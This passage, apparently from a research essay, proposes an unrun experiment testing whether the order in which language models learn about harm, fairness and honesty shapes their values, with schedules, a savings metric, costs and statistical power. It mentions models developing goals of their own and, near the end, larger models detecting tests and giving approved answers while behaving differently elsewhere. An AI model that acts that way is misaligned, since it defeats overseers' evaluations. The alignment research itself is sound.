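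These findings count against the idea that models acquire norms one by one. If models learned norms about harm, fairness and honesty separately, training a model to write insecure code should weaken whichever norm that code violates and leave the others largely intact.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* provides broader evidence that values change together. The researchers used 43,960 questions to rank 265 values in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at successive stages of post-training. Safety-related values rose together when the model trained on example answers, then fell together when it trained on preference pairs. In a separate experiment with a Llama model, three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and sports, all changed the model's values in similar ways.

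A general tendency to refuse requests could explain some of the connection between values. On the original questions, the answer that best expressed a value was often a refusal, so a model that became more willing to comply would score lower on many values at once. When the researchers wrote new questions that avoided refusals, the connection weakened but did not disappear.

The persona selection model also gives a reason to expect that order won't matter in post-training. Its formula multiplies numbers together, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. If post-training followed the formula exactly, a model that learned about harm before honesty would end up with the same character as one that learned about honesty first. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and the results of real training do depend on the order of the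 steps. Still, the closer post-training comes to the formula, the less a developer gains by copying the child's order at that stage.

Supporters of a developmental order can reply that a network has to learn its characters before post-training can select one. The order in which norms appear in pretraining might affect which characters it learns, or how well it understands their reasons. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to training, because children learn from role models too, but that recommendation doesn't address which norm should come first.

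The way values change in a finished model also doesn't show how the model first acquired them. An adult who joins a gang of fraudsters may become less honest and less fair at the same time, even after learning the two norms separately as a child. This spread from one value to another could help developers if teaching a model about harm also improved its fairness and honesty. But to justify starting with harm, they would need evidence that lessons about harm spread further than lessons about fairness or honesty.

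The persona selection model may also be incomplete. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a *user's* message reporting the result of a coin flip. Heads meant the user would ask for a harmless probability exercise, and tails meant the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training will give models more opportunities to develop goals that don't come from any character. Such goals would be new to the model, so the order in which it learned them could matter more than the order in which it learned about characters who already had a full set of values.

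## How a developmental order of values could be tested

Researchers could test the proposal directly by teaching otherwise identical models about harm, fairness and honesty in different orders. The design below is original, and nobody has run it. It tries to separate the effects of order from those of the amount and recency of value data, which complicated earlier experiments on timing.

### Lessons that differ only in the norm

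The experiment needs three sets of documents, one for each norm. If the harm documents were simpler than the honesty documents, a model trained on harm first might do well only because it started with easy material. To prevent this, writers could produce the documents in threes, with the same characters and setting. Suppose two children have a bag of sweets. In the harm document, one child pushes the other over. In the fairness document, one takes most of the sweets. In the honesty document, one hides the bag and says it is empty. Each document should explain what was wrong and work through a case, because Baines and colleagues found that their models learned much less from descriptions without worked cases.

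Reblitz-Richardson used checks that would also work here. The two sentences in each of the harder moral pairs differ in length by at most two words, share at least 60% of their content words and avoid 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder". Meeting these requirements took about five rounds of rewriting. Writers will always need some different words for each of the three norms, such as "share" and "lie", but they can choose words that are about equally common.

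Sets with matching vocabulary can still differ in difficulty, so researchers should train a separate model on each set, count how many documents it needs to reach a chosen score, and revise the sets until the counts are similar.

### Seven training schedules

The procedure for a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, could be:

1. Train the model on three blocks of 5 billion tokens. Each block consists of general text plus 100 million tokens of documents about one norm.
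2. Repeat this for all six possible orders of the three norms. For a seventh model, the shuffled control, spread the same 300 million tokens of documents evenly across the blocks.
3. Train every model on the same final 5 billion tokens, which mix general text with new documents about all three norms.
4. Give every model the same post-training.
5. Repeat everything with five random seeds. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the general text.

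All seven models train on the same documents, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them, as it could in Sam and colleagues' timing experiment. The final mixed phase reduces the advantage of the norm taught last. Zhang and colleagues similarly trained models on shuffled text after a curriculum.

Using all six orders also helps separate the effect of a norm's position from the effect of the norms taught before it. Honesty comes second in two of the orders, once after harm and once after fairness. If researchers test the two models trained in these orders right after the second block, the honesty lessons are equally recent and only the first block differs.

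The learning rate should stay constant through the three blocks and fall only in the final phase. If it fell earlier, the third norm would change the model less than the first, which could be mistaken for an effect of order. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that the best time to introduce mathematics text depended on the learning rate. In its experiments, models received a fixed amount of this text late in training. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, models predicted mathematics better if the text came earlier, mixed with general text. When the rate stayed constant, they did better if all the mathematics came at the end. Models did best when the rate stayed high after the mathematics began and fell only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training.

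*Lost but not erased* also removed the usual late fall in the learning rate, so that it couldn't artificially preserve what the speech models had learned early. This made transcription slightly less accurate. Batch size and weight decay, the gradual shrinking of the parameters, should also be the same in every condition, because Bergsma and colleagues found that both affect how long data continues to influence a model.

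### Conduct, conflicts and survival

The main test would measure what the models do in unfamiliar cases. If the lessons are about children at home and school, the test could be about a hospital, a business or an AI agent that has made a mistake and must decide whether to report it. Models this small often write poor answers, so researchers could instead compare the probabilities a model gives to two complete actions. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that, for small models, measures based on probabilities predicted which training data would work best at larger scale at least as well as counts of correct answers did.

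A second test would put two norms in conflict, for example by asking whether to tell a frightened patient an upsetting truth. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, ranks several norms by priority and scores models so that a higher norm always outweighs the lower ones. A test of training order should record which norm each model puts first, without ranking the norms in advance.

The test should also vary how much must be given up to follow a norm. Baines and colleagues did this with their trading clerk by changing how much more the charter's preferred crew cost than the cheapest one. Models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples kept following the charter as the price gap grew, but models followed it less and less if 2% of their fine-tuning examples favoured profit. A test at only one price gap could miss this difference, just as a sharing game with one low-value eraser could miss a child's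 reluctance to give up four sweets.

To find out whether the values survive, researchers would train the finished models on unrelated material and repeat both tests. They should use more than one kind of material, because the results may depend on which kind they choose. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining. On English questions about moral reasoning, it scored 71.9% after further training on code but 46.4% after general training in helpfulness.

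### Savings

The fourth outcome, savings, measures dependence between norms. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the term in the nineteenth century for the time people save when they relearn something they seem to have forgotten. Here it means the reduction in the number of examples a model needs to learn norm B if it has already learned norm A:

savings = 1 − (documents on B needed after A ÷ documents on B needed after an unrelated lesson)

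The unrelated lesson, perhaps on the rules of a board game, should be as long as the lesson on A. This comparison is needed because a model taught A first might learn B faster just from getting used to the style of the documents.

Two published experiments show that this kind of measurement works in neural networks. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small Qwen model invented facts, such as that the element of a place called Myrorak is zoridium. Comparison copies saw the same names and answers, but never together. All the copies then trained on other facts until the first group had partly forgotten the original ones. Relearning a fact took about 18% less training than learning it from scratch. In *Lost but not erased*, models relearned a forgotten language in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it, and 12.8% fewer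 than models that had started with a different language, so most of the savings came from that particular language.

Both experiments measured how quickly a model relearned the same thing. The developmental proposal also requires that learning one norm make another faster to learn. Researchers could measure this by copying each model after its first block, training the copies on the same general text, and then counting how many documents about each norm the copies need to reach a fixed score.

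The numbers in this table are invented to show what dependence might look like.

| Norm learned first | Savings on harm | Savings on fairness | Savings on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 40% | 24% | 6% |
| Fairness | 5% | 38% | 7% |
| Honesty | 4% | 6% | 42% |

In this example, a model needs 2,000 fairness documents after the board-game lesson but only 1,520 after the harm lesson, which is 24% fewer. Learning fairness first reduces the number of harm documents it needs by only 5%. This asymmetry suggests that learning fairness depends partly on having learned about harm, which would give a developer a reason to teach harm first. Learning either one first does little to reduce the number of honesty documents needed, so the developer could teach honesty at any point.

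An asymmetry could also arise if fairness benefits from almost any moral training. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one task in one language at a time and measured how their performance changed on others. The size of the change depended mostly on the task and language being tested, because some benefited from almost any training. Researchers can check whether this is true of fairness by comparing the numbers within the fairness column. In the invented table, honesty saves only 6% on fairness, so the 24% from harm is not a benefit that any moral lesson would bring.

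In *Skill-it!*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) used a related measure to map which skills help a model learn others. They counted one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on a mixture of both let the model learn the second with no more data than training on it alone. They found 97.4% of the possible links in one set of instructions divided by type, but only 3.9% in a set of legal texts divided by source. A developer would have little reason to start with norms about harm if nearly every norm helped with the others, as in the instructions, or if almost none did, as in the legal texts.

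Chen and colleagues also found that practising the tens digit in addition helped a model learn the ones digit, although the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. A reduction in the training needed therefore shows what helps a particular learner, which may differ from what one would expect from analysing the concepts.

Teaching models about other people's beliefs first would be a useful check on the method, because a learner needs to understand beliefs to distinguish a lie from a mistake. If this lesson did not reduce the training needed to learn honesty, the measure might be too insensitive, or the models might already have learned about beliefs from general text.

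### What the experiment would cost

Magnusson and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. Seven conditions with five seeds each make 35 runs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, this would cost just under $9,000. Writing the documents, post-training and testing would cost extra.

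Tice and colleagues' experiment provides a check on this estimate. They used about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU. At that speed, the 35 runs would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, which should still be within reach of a university group. For comparison, *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a single model of roughly 2 billion parameters for no more than $5,090.

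### How small a difference it could detect

Models trained on the same data with different seeds get different scores. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between 1-billion-parameter models. If the moral tests varied that much, the average for each condition over five seeds would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. After a standard correction for the 21 pairwise comparisons among the seven conditions, only gaps of about 4 points or more would count as reliable, so the experiment would usually miss smaller differences between individual orders. Detecting gaps of 2 points would take about 18 seeds per condition, or about 10,500 GPU-hours.

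Researchers can detect smaller differences by combining conditions. Three of the six orders put harm before fairness, and three put fairness before harm. Comparing these two groups, with 15 runs in each, would usually detect a difference of about 2 points.

Researchers could also use the same seeds in every condition and compare models that share a seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), ordinary models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, while the gain from a synthetic warm-up varied less (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points). But sharing a seed may help less when the experiment changes the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that reshuffling the data alone made the loss vary almost as much as changing both the order and the starting parameters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models varied substantially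 even when the data order stayed fixed.

Scores for narrow topics can vary much more than overall scores. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model for social stereotypes. The highest and lowest overall scores on one test were 3.9 points apart, but on questions about physical appearance they were 19.4 points apart. A test of values would therefore need many questions for each norm and each type of conflict. Before starting all 35 runs, researchers could estimate the variation between seeds from one run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run closely tracks the variation between seeds.

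### What each result would mean

This experiment can test the third premise, that the order of training data changes the values a model generalises, and part of the fourth, that models resemble children in the relevant respects. It can't test the first two premises because they are about children.

| Result after post-training | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All seven conditions do about equally well | Premise 3 is false for these models, or the effect is too small to detect |
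| Order matters, but another order or shuffling works best | Premise 3 is true, but copying the child's order is a mistake |
| The child's order works best, and earlier norms save more on later ones than the reverse | Premise 3 is true, and models have the kind of dependence that premise 4 requires |
| The child's order works best, but the savings are symmetrical | Premise 3 is true, but something other than dependence explains it |
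| The savings are asymmetrical, but shuffling works as well as any order | One norm helps with another, but a model can benefit without anyone ordering the lessons |

The last result is quite plausible, since Chen and colleagues' models benefited from prerequisite skills when they trained on both skills *together*.

Even if order made no difference, the child's order would rank first among the seven about one time in seven. Researchers should therefore state in advance which comparisons they will rely on. They should also decide how similar the conditions' results must be to count as equal, using the variation between seeds as a guide. Zhou set such a limit at 0.03 on a measure of how much two models' answers differed, then found that even models with the same training history differed by at least 0.04 when their seeds were different.

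If the experiment clearly showed that the child's order worked best, a developer could cite that result as the reason to use it, without relying on the argument from child development. The studies of children would have supplied the hypothesis.

### Cheaper versions

Continuing the training of existing models would take much less compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides about 7,000 new checkpoints from models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten seeds are now available at each of five sizes. Researchers could take an early checkpoint from each of the ten largest models and train seven copies of it, one for each condition, on 2 billion tokens each. The 70 runs would take about 240 GPU-hours. Two of these ten models had sudden spikes in their loss and unusual final scores, so researchers should decide beforehand how to treat them.

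Starting every run from the same checkpoint would reduce random variation further. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained three copies of a nearly finished 1.6-billion-parameter model on different data for the last tenth of pretraining, and their average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This design could detect small effects, but the result might apply only to that starting model.

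*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) identifies several families of larger models with public checkpoints, including OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues have released their models, their test questions and about 11 billion tokens of documents. Researchers would have to sort those documents by norm and probably write new ones about fairness.

All but the earliest checkpoints have already been trained on a great deal of text about harm, fairness and honesty. Experiments that start from these checkpoints therefore test the order of lessons added after that training. If they found no effect, order could still matter at the very start of training, when small changes can lead a network to a different solution.

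### Limits of the design

The full experiment has a milder form of the same problem, because the general text in every block also contains moral content. A null result might mean that the models had learned the norms from that text before the ordered lessons could make a difference. Filtering out the moral content would help test this, but would be hard to do without removing most stories and conversations.

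Results from a 1-billion-parameter model may not apply to larger ones. Baines and colleagues found that their midtraining documents changed the behaviour of larger models but had no effect on that of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model at any dose they tried. A small model might therefore learn nothing from the lessons, whatever their order. Order also sometimes affects small models more than large ones, so researchers should repeat any positive result at two or more sizes.

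Asking a model to choose between two written actions is also a weak test of its conduct, but small models can't do tests that are much harder. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer to questions about bias, even when shown five examples. Tice and colleagues' models were much larger but still couldn't do realistic tasks with tools.

Larger models can do such tasks, but they may also detect that they are being tested. If they all gave the approved answer for that reason, the seven conditions would look the same even if the models behaved differently elsewhere. Researchers could place some of the moral choices inside ordinary work, such as summarising a report that contains the model's own mistake, and check whether the conditions differ more there than in obvious tests.
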